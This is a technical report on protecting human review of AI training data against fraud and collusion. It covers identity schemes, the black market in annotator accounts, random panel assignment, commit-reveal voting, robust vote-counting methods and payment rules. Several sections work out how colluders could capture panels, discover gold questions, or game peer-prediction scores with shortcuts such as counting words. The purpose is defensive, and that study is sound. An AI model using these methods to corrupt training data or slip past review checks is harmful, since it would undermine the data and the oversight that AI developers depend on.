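*Proof-of-personhood* schemes are meant to show that each account belongs to a different living person, ideally without revealing who. World, formerly called Worldcoin, photographs people's irises and gives them a digital credential. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority barred World's operator from paying people for scans, because payment could undermine free consent. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data that the project had collected there. One legal decision could stop a network that relied on this scheme from recruiting new reviewers in a whole country.

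Another scheme, Idena, has members solve short puzzles at the same time, which prevents one person from taking the test repeatedly. Some organisers got round this by paying people to take the test and keeping control of their accounts. So simultaneous testing can show that many people took part, but not that they will vote independently.

Credentials are most useful for specialist work. A network could look up a pharmacist's licence in a public register and write to the address listed there, which would stop someone who had copied the licence number. Requiring credentials would also shrink the pool of reviewers, and those in it would be more likely to know one another.

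Reputation delays an attack. If a new account's votes count for little until it has answered enough gold questions correctly, an attacker must do months of honest reviewing before the account has much influence. The network benefits from that work, but the account may not stay honest afterwards, and its good reputation makes it more valuable to a buyer.

Deposits are the easiest check to run without an identity authority, but they favour the rich. At $100 per account, 250 accounts would tie up $25,000, which a company with an interest in the result could easily afford. Whether a deposit deters cheating depends on its size and on the chance of getting caught, which the next section examines.

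### The trade in verified accounts

Documents, scans and credentials establish who opened an account, but that person can let someone else use it. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation, describes a black market in accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for AI training work. Outlier pays different rates in different countries, so workers in Kenya or India can earn more through a European or American account. Some buy an account, while others work through someone else's and share the pay with the owner. Sellers also offered accounts on other platforms, including Prolific.

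In one experiment, a reporter posed as a resident of Spain. A man with a Kenyan phone number, "Felix", offered to open an Outlier account using the reporter's phone number and identity document. Felix connected through a *residential proxy*, a service that made his internet traffic appear to come from a Spanish home. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification, so the experiment did not show whether the account would have passed verification. Felix claimed to obtain ten accounts a day.

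The reporter also tried to buy an account advertised at $70. The seller received $100, demanded another $50 and never handed over the account. In another test, a reporter posed as a Romanian account owner offering 40 per cent of the earnings to whoever did the work. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer, and one said that a Canadian owner already gave him half.

The evidence that this market exists is strong, but it does not show how many of the advertised accounts work. One man told the reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests the platform catches some of them. Outlier said it verified every contributor's identity and monitored behaviour for fraud. It did not directly answer whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the work themselves.

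Other reports suggest that the practice is widespread. Briefly's *AI training is booming*, a news summary, counts at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake AI training accounts, about 40 of which have been removed. Fortune's *Black-market groups on Facebook are reportedly selling Uber and DoorDash accounts* (2025) reports a similar trade among drivers, in which bought accounts let people bypass background checks. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes data workers who keep several accounts in case a platform suspends one. These workers may mean no harm, but if two accounts held by one worker are assigned to the same panel, the network will count that person's judgement twice.

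The buyers in these reports wanted wages, and none is known to have tried to corrupt data. However, an attacker could buy accounts in the same market. At the advertised price of $70 each, 250 accounts would cost $17,500, plus any money lost to dishonest sellers.

A network could check reviewers' faces against their identity documents at random moments during a session. These checks would catch many people using someone else's account, but would require the network or a contractor to handle more biometric data. They would not catch account owners who use their own accounts but vote as someone else tells them.

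### When the identity provider fails

A network that relies on one identity provider has a single point of failure. The provider could invent reviewers, refuse to certify people it dislikes, or stop all recruitment by going out of business. It may also have an interest in the audit's result. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind World, so a network that reviewed OpenAI's data would have reason not to depend on World alone.

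Some network designers rely on an identity authority without realising it. Douceur describes a storage system that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the organisation that allocates them. A privacy feature proposed for a newer version of the internet's addressing system would have weakened the storage system's protection against false identities, although the feature had nothing to do with storage. A review network that allows one account per phone number similarly depends on how easily people can get numbers from telephone companies.

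Using several providers helps only if the network combines them carefully. If it accepts a certificate from any of five providers, an attacker can choose the most careless one, and one person may be able to obtain five identities by registering with all of them. Requiring certificates from two providers makes forgery harder but excludes people who can obtain only one.

Another option is to give each provider at most one seat on a panel of five. A corrupt provider could then fill only one seat, however many reviewers it invented. To control a majority, an attacker would need three corrupt providers, or people who had enrolled with several providers. Every provider would need enough reviewers with the right skills, which may be unrealistic for rare languages or specialist subjects.

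### Random assignment

If reviewers can choose their items, three colluders can control any five-person panel. *Random assignment* prevents this by drawing each panel from the whole pool, so colluders need a large share of the pool to control many panels.

Suppose 20 per cent of a large pool colludes. The chance that exactly three members of a five-person panel are colluders is 10(0.2³)(0.8²), or 5.12 per cent. Adding the chances of four and five gives a 5.8 per cent chance of a colluding majority. For a fifteen-person panel, where a majority is eight, the chance is 0.4 per cent. The table converts such figures into the number of captured items, those with colluding majorities on their panels.

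| Colluders' share of the pool | Captured items per 100,000, panels of five | Captured items per 100,000, panels of fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 856 | 3 |
| 20% | 5,792 | 424 |
| 30% | 16,308 | 5,001 |
| 40% | 31,744 | 21,310 |

Larger panels help most when colluders are few, and they make results worse once colluders exceed half the pool. They also triple the work, from 500,000 judgements to 1.5 million.

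These figures understate the damage, because colluders can also change the outcome on panels where they are a minority if honest reviewers make mistakes. Suppose honest reviewers catch 70 per cent of bad items and make independent errors, while the 20 per cent who collude accept every bad item. A randomly chosen panel member flags a bad item with probability 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. A majority vote of five reviewers catches 61 per cent of bad items, compared with 84 per cent if everyone is honest. A majority vote of fifteen catches 68 per cent instead of 95 per cent. If 1,000 of the 100,000 items are bad, the fifteen-person panels miss about 318 of them, although colluders hold a majority on only about four of those 1,000 panels.

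Rejecting an item when at least two of its five reviewers flag it would raise the share of bad items caught to 88 per cent. But colluders may instead want to block good data, perhaps because a competitor supplied it. If honest reviewers wrongly flag 5 per cent of good items and colluders flag all of them, the two-flag rule rejects 35 per cent of good items, compared with 9 per cent under majority rule. Requiring fewer flags therefore helps colluders block good items even as it stops more bad ones, and a similar trade-off applies to the signatures of tallying organisations.

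The draw of reviewers also has to be final. If a supplier can withdraw an item and resubmit it to a new panel, it has about an even chance that the colluding 20 per cent will control at least one panel in twelve attempts. The network should therefore record every submission and treat near-copies as the same item.

Small groups of specialists need separate protection. If only twelve reviewers read Swahili and five of them collude, they will hold a majority on 31 per cent of five-person Swahili panels, even if they are a negligible share of the whole network. The network should therefore calculate the risk for each group it draws panels from.

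Whoever controls the draw that selects reviewers can choose friendly panels. To prevent this, several organisations could each commit to a secret number and then disclose it, with the sum of the numbers determining the panel. None of them could predict the sum in advance as long as at least one chose its number at random and kept it secret until the others had committed. However, the last organisation to disclose can work out the result first and withhold its number if it dislikes the panel. The rules therefore need a way to recover a missing number, for example from pieces that the other organisations hold, because starting again would give the organisation that withheld it another chance at a favourable panel.

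### Commit-reveal voting

Random assignment does not prevent a lazy reviewer from copying votes that are already visible. *Commit-reveal* voting does, by making every reviewer commit to a vote before anyone discloses one. It uses the hash commitments described in the first section, in the following order:

1. The network assigns the item and sets a deadline for commitments.
2. Each reviewer judges the item privately. Her software publishes a hash of the item's number, her identity, her vote and a long random number.
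3. When every panel member has published a hash, or the deadline has passed, the network accepts no more commitments.
4. Each reviewer discloses her vote and random number, which anyone can check against the hash.
5. The network counts the valid votes and applies a rule, fixed in advance, to those that are missing.

The hash must include the reviewer's identity because otherwise a reviewer could copy a colleague's hash, wait for her to disclose her vote and number, and repeat them. With identities included, the copied hash would not match the copyist's name. The network also needs the rule for missing votes because a reviewer who sees that she is about to lose might refuse to disclose hers. It could withhold her fee and call in a replacement, who would have to judge the item without seeing the earlier votes.

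Committing to votes before revealing them does not prevent reviewers from agreeing beforehand how to vote. Suppose three reviewers decide in a private chat to accept everything from a certain supplier. Each commits to "accept" with a different random number, so their hashes look unrelated. When they disclose their votes and numbers, every hash matches its vote, and the network records a valid majority. Hiding the panel's membership would make it harder for them to find one another, but reviewers who have already agreed on a rule do not need to know who shares their panel. A reviewer can also prove to a briber how she voted by showing him her random number, which is a problem for the token-voting systems discussed later.

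### Counting votes when some reviewers are hostile

The network can also look for colluders in the voting record. Dawid-Skene, the algorithm that estimates reviewers' accuracy from their votes, is poorly suited to this because it rewards agreement, which colluders can easily produce.

Ueda and colleagues added simulated workers to four real datasets until these workers supplied half of all labels. When the added workers answered at random, Dawid-Skene and GLAD, a similar method that also estimates each item's difficulty, remained accurate. When the added workers colluded by all giving the same randomly chosen answer, both methods and majority voting became much less accurate on every dataset. Giving less weight to workers who answer many items improved all three methods. This remedy suited the experiment, in which every colluder answered every item, but it would be less useful against colluders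 who answer no more items than other workers.

Other researchers have designed methods specifically to handle hostile reviewers. These methods differ in how many such reviewers they tolerate and in what information the network must already have.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) showed that a network can find good items even if most reviewers are hostile and coordinate perfectly. Reliable reviewers tend to rank items in roughly the same order, so they form a large group with similar ratings. If at least 20 per cent of reviewers are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The network's manager then rates a few random items and chooses the group that agrees best with those ratings.

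The manager's ratings are essential when reliable reviewers are a minority. Without them, a hostile majority could copy the pattern of honest ratings but apply it to different items, and the votes alone would not reveal which group was honest. The method also needs random assignment and reliable reviewers whose errors are independent. Under these conditions, it has at least a 99 per cent chance of selecting a set of items whose average quality is almost as high as that of the best set of the same size. It does not guarantee that every selected item is good.

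If the pool of reviewers grows in proportion to the number of items, the workload of the manager and of each reviewer does not increase. That workload can still be enormous. If α is the reliable share of reviewers, β the share of items to select and ε the permitted loss of average quality, the guarantee requires each reviewer to rate a number of items proportional to 1/(βα³ε⁴). With β = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this expression is about 1.4 million for α = 0.2 and about 22,000 for α = 0.8. The theorem does not specify the constant factor, which could raise or lower both figures. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the requirement is probably higher than necessary. For now, the result mainly shows that a review can succeed even when most reviewers are hostile.

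It also suggests a practical audit. The manager rates items after everyone else has voted, so colluders cannot adapt to those ratings. A network could similarly wait until reviewers had committed their votes, then send a random sample of items to trusted experts. Unlike gold questions prepared in advance, these items would have no special features for colluders to recognise. But whoever supplies the trusted ratings effectively chooses which reviewers to believe, so the experts should come from several organisations.

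*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) describes a method that needs only one trusted reviewer, or an honest majority, to tell the honest group of reviewers from the hostile one. For accept-or-reject votes, the method requires more than four honest reviewers, so a pool of 100 could in principle contain about 95 hostile ones. The honest reviewers must be better than chance, differ in their patterns of error and make mistakes independently. The hostile reviewers must not see honest votes before casting their own, which commit-reveal voting can help to ensure.

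A network without trusted ratings needs an honest majority. The method in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) requires at least *n*/2 + 2 honest reviewers in a pool of *n*. A pool of 20 can therefore contain eight hostile reviewers, and a pool of 100 can contain 48. The hostile reviewers may collude perfectly, but the honest ones must be right more than half the time, with the same accuracy on every item.

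The method starts from how often two reviewers agree. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, the probability that they agree is

1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁*e*₂ + 2*c*

where *c* measures how far their chances of error rise and fall together from item to item. An honest reviewer with constant accuracy has *c* = 0 with everyone, including colluders. The algorithm therefore looks for a group of more than half the reviewers whose agreement rates fit the formula with *c* = 0. Kleindessner and Awasthi show that if only half the reviewers are honest, the same agreement rates can have two explanations, with a different half honest in each.

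The estimated error rates are guaranteed to approach the true ones as the agreement rates become more precise, and the network can then use the estimates to weight votes. But halving the bound on the error requires two reviewers to share 256 times as many items, because the bound is proportional to the fourth root of the imprecision in the agreement rates, and that imprecision is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of shared items. Real reviewers also find some items harder than others, so honest reviewers misled by the same guideline could look like colluders.

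In a large network, most pairs of reviewers may have no items in common. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) presents a method for this situation. It estimates a reviewer's skill from how often she agrees with each colleague who has judged the same items, given the current estimate of that colleague's skill. It then discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest results, averages the rest, and repeats this for everyone until the estimates settle. The method needs no trusted ratings, but the network must set an upper limit on the number of hostile colleagues any reviewer is likely to have.

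With random assignment, the method tolerates a hostile share of up to about 1/(2 ln ln *n*) in a large pool of *n* reviewers. The formula gives about 26 per cent for 1,000 reviewers and 16 per cent for 10 billion, although the proof concerns pools that grow without limit. Below this share, the method recovers the skills of the honest reviewers if each has constant accuracy and makes independent errors. The network can then weight their votes by skill, but individual verdicts may still be wrong.

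Ma and Olshevsky tested the method on 17 public datasets, replacing randomly chosen workers with simulated hostile ones. It had the lowest error on 16 of them, and on several large datasets it still worked when about half the workers were hostile, far more than the theory guarantees. It did not lead on the remaining dataset, apparently because the ordinary workers were unreliable. When nobody was hostile, other methods sometimes did better. In separate tests on artificial data, the most damaging colluders gave some correct answers, coordinated closely and had items in common with many other reviewers.

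All these methods use reports on many items to assess reviewers. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2025) studied a simpler rule for a single item. If at most *k* reviewers are hostile, the network discards the *k* highest and *k* lowest reports and averages the rest. Guo and Kong prove that this gives the best worst-case result for yes-or-no reports when reviewers are equally accurate, the hostile share is small enough and the penalty is proportional to the size of the error.

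With five votes and *k* = 1, four flags and one pass give an estimate of 100 per cent that the item is bad, while three flags and two passes give 67 per cent. The rule removes equal numbers of votes from both ends, so it never reverses a majority and cannot correct the result when most of the panel is colluding. Guo and Kong tested it on image-recognition programs. Neither their experiments nor those by Ueda's and Ma's teams involved people who had agreed to cheat, and such people might change tactics once they knew how the network counted their votes.

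## Paying reviewers so that careful work earns most

A reviewer who doesn't read the items can do as much harm as colluders who vote falsely on purpose. Careful checking takes effort, and laziness is hard to spot when most items are good. If 90 per cent of items are good, a *blanket approver*, who accepts everything unread, is right 90 per cent of the time. A reviewer who reads every item and judges good and bad items alike with 80 per cent accuracy looks worse, even though she catches four in five bad items and the blanket approver catches none. The blanket approver looks even more accurate when bad items are rarer, and is right 99 per cent of the time if only 1 per cent are bad.

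### Piece rates and rejected work

A fixed fee per item, or *piece rate*, rewards reviewers for approving everything without checking. Suppose the fee is 50 cents and a careful check takes two minutes. A careful reviewer earns $15 an hour, while one who clicks "accept" every five seconds earns $360. Doubling the fee doubles both figures, so higher pay does not by itself favour careful work. It may attract more skilled people, and it means reviewers lose more income if the network dismisses them for cheating. Hourly pay removes the reason to hurry, but a reviewer can still approve everything and spend the rest of the hour on something else.

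Reviewers can do poor work without cheating. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite studies that found more than 20 per cent of labels unreliable in many preference datasets, and they list exhaustion and lack of expertise among the common causes. A network that refuses to pay for work it considers poor will therefore also leave some honest reviewers unpaid, especially if its test is short. For example, if reviewers must answer 18 of 20 test questions correctly, someone who is right 90 per cent of the time fails on 32 per cent of attempts.

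A reviewer whose work is rejected without a reason cannot tell whether she misread the guidelines, had bad luck or was marked against a wrong answer key. Some data workers already keep spare accounts in case a platform suspends one, so harsh rejections may encourage the false identities that a network is trying to prevent. Lax platforms also annoy honest workers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) quotes someone who had earned almost $2,000 on Outlier and complained about people who cheated and then protested when they lost their accounts and pay.

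A fairer arrangement would pay a basic rate for all assigned work and add a bonus for accuracy on test questions. Reviewers who lost the bonus would see the questions they got wrong and could appeal. This would reveal which questions were tests, so the network would have to keep writing new ones.

### Gold questions

Gold questions, which are items with known answers hidden among ordinary ones, are the most direct way to measure accuracy. Enough of them must be bad to expose a reviewer who approves everything. If they matched a dataset in which 1 per cent of items are bad, that reviewer would score about 99 per cent. Some must also be good, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get full marks.

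The number of bad gold questions needed depends on the kind of carelessness the network is meant to detect. A careful reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.7 misses three in a row only 2.7 per cent of the time, so three are nearly enough to expose a reviewer who approves everything. A reviewer who reads half the items and accepts the rest has a sensitivity of 0.35. It takes about 20 bad gold questions to tell her from the careful reviewer with a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction. If she reads four items in five, it takes about 125.

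Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend monitoring an annotator with a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred, that have indisputable answers and look like the rest of the work. To find candidates among preference pairs, they use a *reward model*, a program trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They select the pairs on which the model is most confident and suggest that experts remove any unsuitable ones. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's predictions matched the human labels for more than 90 per cent of the tenth of pairs on which it was most confident.

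They tested the idea with 90 annotators on Prolific. Some of the gold questions were ordinary-looking pairs chosen in this way, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", which mainly tests whether someone has looked at the screen. They compared annotators who got every gold question right with those who got at least one wrong. The difference in accuracy on the remaining work was larger when the gold questions looked ordinary.

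Gold questions that a reward model finds easy are probably easy for a chatbot too, so a reviewer who copies a chatbot's answers would pass. A network should therefore add difficult gold questions, for instance by having specialists insert subtle errors into good items.

Reviewers can identify gold questions by comparing notes. Suppose 5,000 reviewers read 1,000 items each, so that each of a million items is read by five people. Two reviewers would share fewer than one ordinary item on average. If each also received 20 gold questions from a bank of 100, they would share four of those on average. Most of the items they shared would therefore be gold questions, and a colluding group could soon identify the whole bank. A bank of 2,000 would reduce the average overlap to 0.2, but someone would have to write 2,000 questions. A hundred may be enough to assess one annotator, but too few for a network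 that reuses them. The audit described in the previous section avoids this problem because experts judge a random sample after the vote.

Whoever writes the answer key could pass it to friends, or drive out reviewers who disagree with a faulty guideline by marking their correct answers as wrong. Several organisations should therefore contribute questions, and none should supply enough to fail a reviewer on its own. They could publish a hash of each answer before using the question, then disclose the answer when they retire the question so that reviewers can challenge it.

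### Monitoring and paying preference annotators

Preference rankings often have no indisputable answer, which makes careless work harder to recognise. Liu, Wang and colleagues model an annotator who judges a share η of the pairs carefully and picks at random for the rest. The company cannot observe η, so it has to estimate η from a sample of the annotator's work.

One method is to have an expert check the sample. On three of four public preference datasets, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 pairs per annotator to keep errors reasonably low, because people are close to evenly divided on most pairs. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week and the company assesses her weekly, the expert might have to check several hundred of them. At that point the company could pay the expert to do the labelling instead. The fourth dataset had clearer preferences and needed far fewer checks.

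The alternative that Liu, Wang and colleagues propose is to show the annotator some pairs twice. If she contradicts herself with probability δ/2 when she is careful, her two labels match with probability

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

An annotator who answers at random matches her own earlier answers half the time, while a careful annotator with perfectly stable preferences always matches them. The company does not need an expert for this check, and the annotator's preferences do not have to agree with other people's. In most of the researchers' calculations, checking annotators against themselves was more informative than checking them against an expert, especially on the dataset with the most evenly divided preferences.

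The advantage depends on δ being small. One of their simulations sets δ at 0.02, so that careful annotators contradict themselves 1 per cent of the time. About 60 repeated pairs are then enough to tell a careful annotator from one who guesses at random on a fifth of them, with at most a 5 per cent chance of misjudging either one. But in the experiment described earlier, people who repeated their comparisons after three days contradicted themselves 32 per cent of the time. If careful people are that inconsistent, the same test needs about 1,900 repeated pairs.

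Repeating items also fails to catch reviewers who approve everything, since they never contradict themselves. With preference pairs, a company can catch annotators who always choose the first answer by swapping the order, but there is no similar check for accept-or-reject votes.

Both papers then study how to base pay on such measurements. The company announces a payment rule, and the annotator chooses how much effort to make. Her pay depends on *n* monitored items, so luck affects it. Because she dislikes risk, the company must pay her extra to accept it. Both papers examine how quickly, as *n* grows, the company's result approaches what it could achieve if it saw her effort directly.

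With a bonus for reaching a pass mark, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* ln *n*). With *linear* pay, which rises steadily with the share of monitored items the annotator gets right, it shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make it shrink faster. Increasing *n* from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter under linear pay but only to about 44 per cent under the bonus. As monitoring improves, an annotator facing a pass mark can reduce her effort until she is only just above it, so some risk of failing remains. Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the pass-mark result to many other kinds of measurement.

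The proofs assume that annotators can vary their effort continuously. Earlier work by Frick and colleagues found that a pass-mark bonus was the best rule when people could choose from only a few levels of effort. The results also describe rates of improvement for large *n*, so they do not determine the best rule for a small sample. Neither paper compares the two rules on real annotators. Even so, linear pay seems the better choice for a review network. The reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time would earn about 90 per cent of the bonus. With a pass mark of 18 out of 20, she would earn nothing about a third of the time.

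### Paying for agreement

Peer prediction scores reviewers by comparing their reports with one another's, so it needs no known answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the idea in 2005. Their version required the designer to know in advance how reviewers' judgements were related, as *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains. Later versions avoid this by comparing reports on several items.

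Simply paying reviewers to agree does not work. Take the dataset with 90 per cent good items and reviewers who are right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Two honest reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Two blanket approvers agree on every item. Even a lone blanket approver does better than her honest colleagues. An honest reviewer accepts 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 per cent, of items, and the blanket approver agrees with her on all of those. Every reviewer therefore has a reason to stop reading the items.

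Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve this by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. The procedure for two reviewers, Ana and Ben, is as follows:

1. Choose an item that both have judged. Award one point if they agree.
2. Choose another item that Ana has judged and a different one that Ben has judged. Deduct one point if those two verdicts match.
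3. Repeat this for other items, and pay each reviewer in proportion to the total.

Neither of them knows which items will count for the award and which for the deduction. Two honest verdicts on unrelated items are both "accept" with probability 0.74² and both "reject" with probability 0.26², so they match with probability 0.6152. The average score is

0.68 − 0.6152 = 0.0648

Two reviewers who approve everything always match on both the shared item and the unrelated items, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. A reviewer who approves everything and is paired with an honest one scores 0.74 − 0.74 = 0, and reviewers who toss a coin also average zero. Only a reviewer whose verdicts depend on the item can expect to earn anything.

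If honest reviewers have accuracy *a* and a share *p* of the items are bad, the average score is 2(2*a* − 1)²*p*(1 − *p*). Dasgupta and Ghosh print the formula without the first 2, which does not affect their conclusions.

### The guarantees and the payments they require

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest reporting is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no reviewer can gain by changing her behaviour if the others don't change theirs. No other equilibrium pays more. The result holds even when reviewers differ in skill and use different strategies on different items. It assumes two possible verdicts, reviewers who are right at least half the time when they try, and no collusion between the reviewers being compared. Items must also look interchangeable before anyone reads them, and payments must be large enough to cover the effort.

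The last condition can be expensive. If careful reading costs a reviewer 50 cents' worth of time, each point must be worth at least 0.50/0.0648, or $7.72. Some scores are negative, and reviewers will not want to pay the network, so Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score. A blanket approver would then earn an average of $7.72 per item and a careful reviewer $8.22, so the network would pay more than $8 to get 50 cents' worth of work. Letting gains and losses cancel out over a large batch would be cheaper, but some careful reviewers would still end up with nothing.

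When bad items are rare, a careful reviewer's score depends more on luck. If 10 per cent of items are bad, she needs to judge about 400 for her total to have a 97.5 per cent chance of being above zero. If 1 per cent are bad, her average score falls to 0.0071 and she needs to judge about 33,000. Peer prediction is therefore poorly suited to a nearly clean dataset unless the network first mixes in suspicious items at random.

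Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the method to questions with more than two answers and found that the simple version can then reward misreporting. For example, when reviewers grade essays from 1 to 5, one often gives a 1 where another gives a 2. Both can raise their scores by reporting 1 whenever they think the grade is 1 or 2. The simple version is safe when one reviewer's honest answer makes every other answer less likely from a colleague. Among 104 grading questions from online courses, this condition held for about a third of those with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

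Their remedy, called *correlated agreement*, counts two answers as matching if they occur together on the same item more often than chance would predict. A 1 and a 2 can then count as a match, so a reviewer gains nothing by changing a 2 to a 1. Shnayder and colleagues prove that, on average, no pair of strategies earns more than honest reporting, and a reviewer who ignores the items earns zero. The theorem holds with as few as two reviewers and three items if the designer knows which answers tend to occur together. Otherwise the network must learn this from many reports, and the guarantee becomes approximate.

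### How the incentives can still fail

Honest reporting pays best if everyone does it, but not everyone necessarily will. If all the other reviewers approve everything, a careful reviewer also scores zero and has wasted her effort, so blanket approval is an equilibrium too. If half of the others approve everything, her average score falls by half, and a point must be worth $15.43 to cover the same 50 cents of effort. A network that starts with too many lazy reviewers may therefore never recruit careful ones. Reversing every vote is another equilibrium and pays the same as honesty. It seems unlikely, though, because reviewers would have to coordinate without gaining anything.

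Trusted reviewers can remove these equilibria. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if every item has some chance, however small, of having a reliable and honest reviewer, careful reporting becomes essentially the only equilibrium. The network does not need to know which reviewers these are, but the rarer they are, the more it has to pay for each point to make careful work worthwhile.

A more serious problem is that reviewers can base their answers on something irrelevant. Colluding reviewers might accept items with an even number of words and reject the rest. Any two of them would then agree on every shared item but on only half of unrelated pairs, for a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. That is almost eight times what honest reviewers earn, and they could have a computer count the words without reading the items themselves. Shnayder and colleagues discuss similar shortcuts, such as grading an essay by its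 length or a picture by the colour of one pixel. Honest reporting is unlikely to score higher than such a shortcut when bad items are rare and hard to recognise.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue for checking some reports against a trusted evaluator instead. Their simplest rule pays a reviewer for agreeing with the evaluator on a random share of items and pays her for the rest whatever she reports. They show that this gives stronger incentives than many forms of peer prediction while using fewer trusted evaluations. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale required. Gao and colleagues have the better case for a review network, because trusted checks also work against reviewers who agree on a shortcut.

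The payment must still account for how rare bad items are. If 90 per cent of items are good, the network could award nine points for a correct verdict on a bad item and one point for a correct verdict on a good one. A reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time would average 1.44 points per checked item, while one who accepts everything or rejects everything would average 0.9.

### Bayesian truth serum

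Another way to pay reviewers is *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each reviewer gives her own verdict and estimates what share of the others will give each verdict. She earns more if her verdict is more common than the reviewers predicted. Suppose reviewers predict on average that 15 per cent will reject an item, but 30 per cent do. Those who rejected it score ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and those who accepted it score ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. Reviewers also receive a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions.

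The reasoning behind this method is that people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so each expects her honest answer to be surprisingly popular. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes it as the first peer-prediction method for a single question that works even if the designer doesn't know how people's judgements are related. It could help a network review an unusual item that it cannot compare with others.

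However, its guarantee requires very many reports on each item, and most networks can pay for only a few. A later version works with small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that giving the same answer to everything earns its maximum reward. Reviewers also have to estimate percentages for every item, a tedious task that most people do badly.

### Detecting labels copied from a chatbot

Many crowd workers already use chatbots, which give reviewers a shared signal even if they don't conspire. Suppose a chatbot is right on 80 per cent of both good and bad items, like the honest reviewers in the example, and two reviewers copy the same answers from it. They agree on every shared item and on 61.52 per cent of unrelated pairs, so they score 0.385 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compared with 0.065 for honest reviewers.

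*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to this problem. The network has a chatbot label the same items and groups them by its answers. It then scores reviewers as before, but draws the shared and unrelated items from the same group. Within the group the chatbot accepted, two reviewers who copy the chatbot always vote "accept", so they match equally often on shared and unrelated items and score zero. Honest reviewers still agree for reasons the chatbot's label does not capture. If their errors are independent of the chatbot's, their scores average 0.054, slightly less than before.

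The method's strong guarantee is that no form of cheating can pay noticeably more than honest work. It requires cheating reviewers' labels to have almost no connection to the truth, or to each other, after the network has adjusted for its own chatbot's labels. The weak guarantee covers only reviewers who judge some items honestly and guess or copy the rest. It requires two honest people's labels to be more closely related, after the same adjustment, than two chatbot labels or an honest person's label and a chatbot label.

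Zhang and colleagues checked these conditions on two collections of human labels. In one, workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people recruited through Prolific compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Five language models, including GPT-4, supplied the AI labels. The conditions for the strong guarantee generally failed, because even two answers from the same model remained related after the researchers accounted for a third. The condition for the weak guarantee held consistently when the network used the same model as the cheats, but not always when it used a different one.

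The researchers then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label 90 per cent of the time and guessed the rest of the time. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, averaged over different mixtures, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Labelling task | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Dawid-Skene | Adapted method |
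|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferred answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The adapted method scored slightly higher than correlated agreement on comments and much higher on preferences, and it was also more reliable. In the worst tenth of the preference trials, correlated agreement scored 0.43 or less, so it ranked cheats above honest workers more often than not. The corresponding figure for the adapted method was 0.77. Labelling half the items with AI was usually enough for the adapted method to beat correlated agreement.

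These tests treated all the original workers as honest, although some may have cheated. The simulated cheats also did not try to avoid detection. When cheats are few, or each uses a different model, Dawid-Skene and similar methods work well and can do better. If the network does not know which model the cheats use, Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each reviewer against several models and keeping her lowest score.

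The method also assumes that human judgement is the right standard. If AI becomes much more accurate than the reviewers, their remaining agreement may reflect shared human mistakes, and the network would pay for those. In a network that openly provides AI assistance, a reviewer who rightly accepts the assistant's evidence may also earn less than one who ignores it. The method therefore suits subjective judgements best, and expert checks are safer for factual questions.

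### When a deposit deters false votes

All the payment rules so far assume that reviewers care only about their pay from the network. A supplier might offer a reviewer far more to pass its bad items, and a deposit, or *stake*, is meant to outweigh such an offer. Suppose a false vote gains her *G* if it goes undetected. The network detects it with probability *d*, in which case she loses her stake *S* and gets none of the gain. Her expected profit is

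(1 − *d*)*G* − *dS*

This is negative only if

*S* > *G*(1 − *d*)/*d*

For a gain of $50 and a 10 per cent chance of detection, the stake must exceed $450. If the briber pays in advance and the reviewer keeps the money even if caught, the stake must exceed *G*/*d*, or $500.

| Chance of detection | Stake needed to deter a $50 gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than $50 |
| 10% | more than $450 |
| 1% | more than $4,950 |

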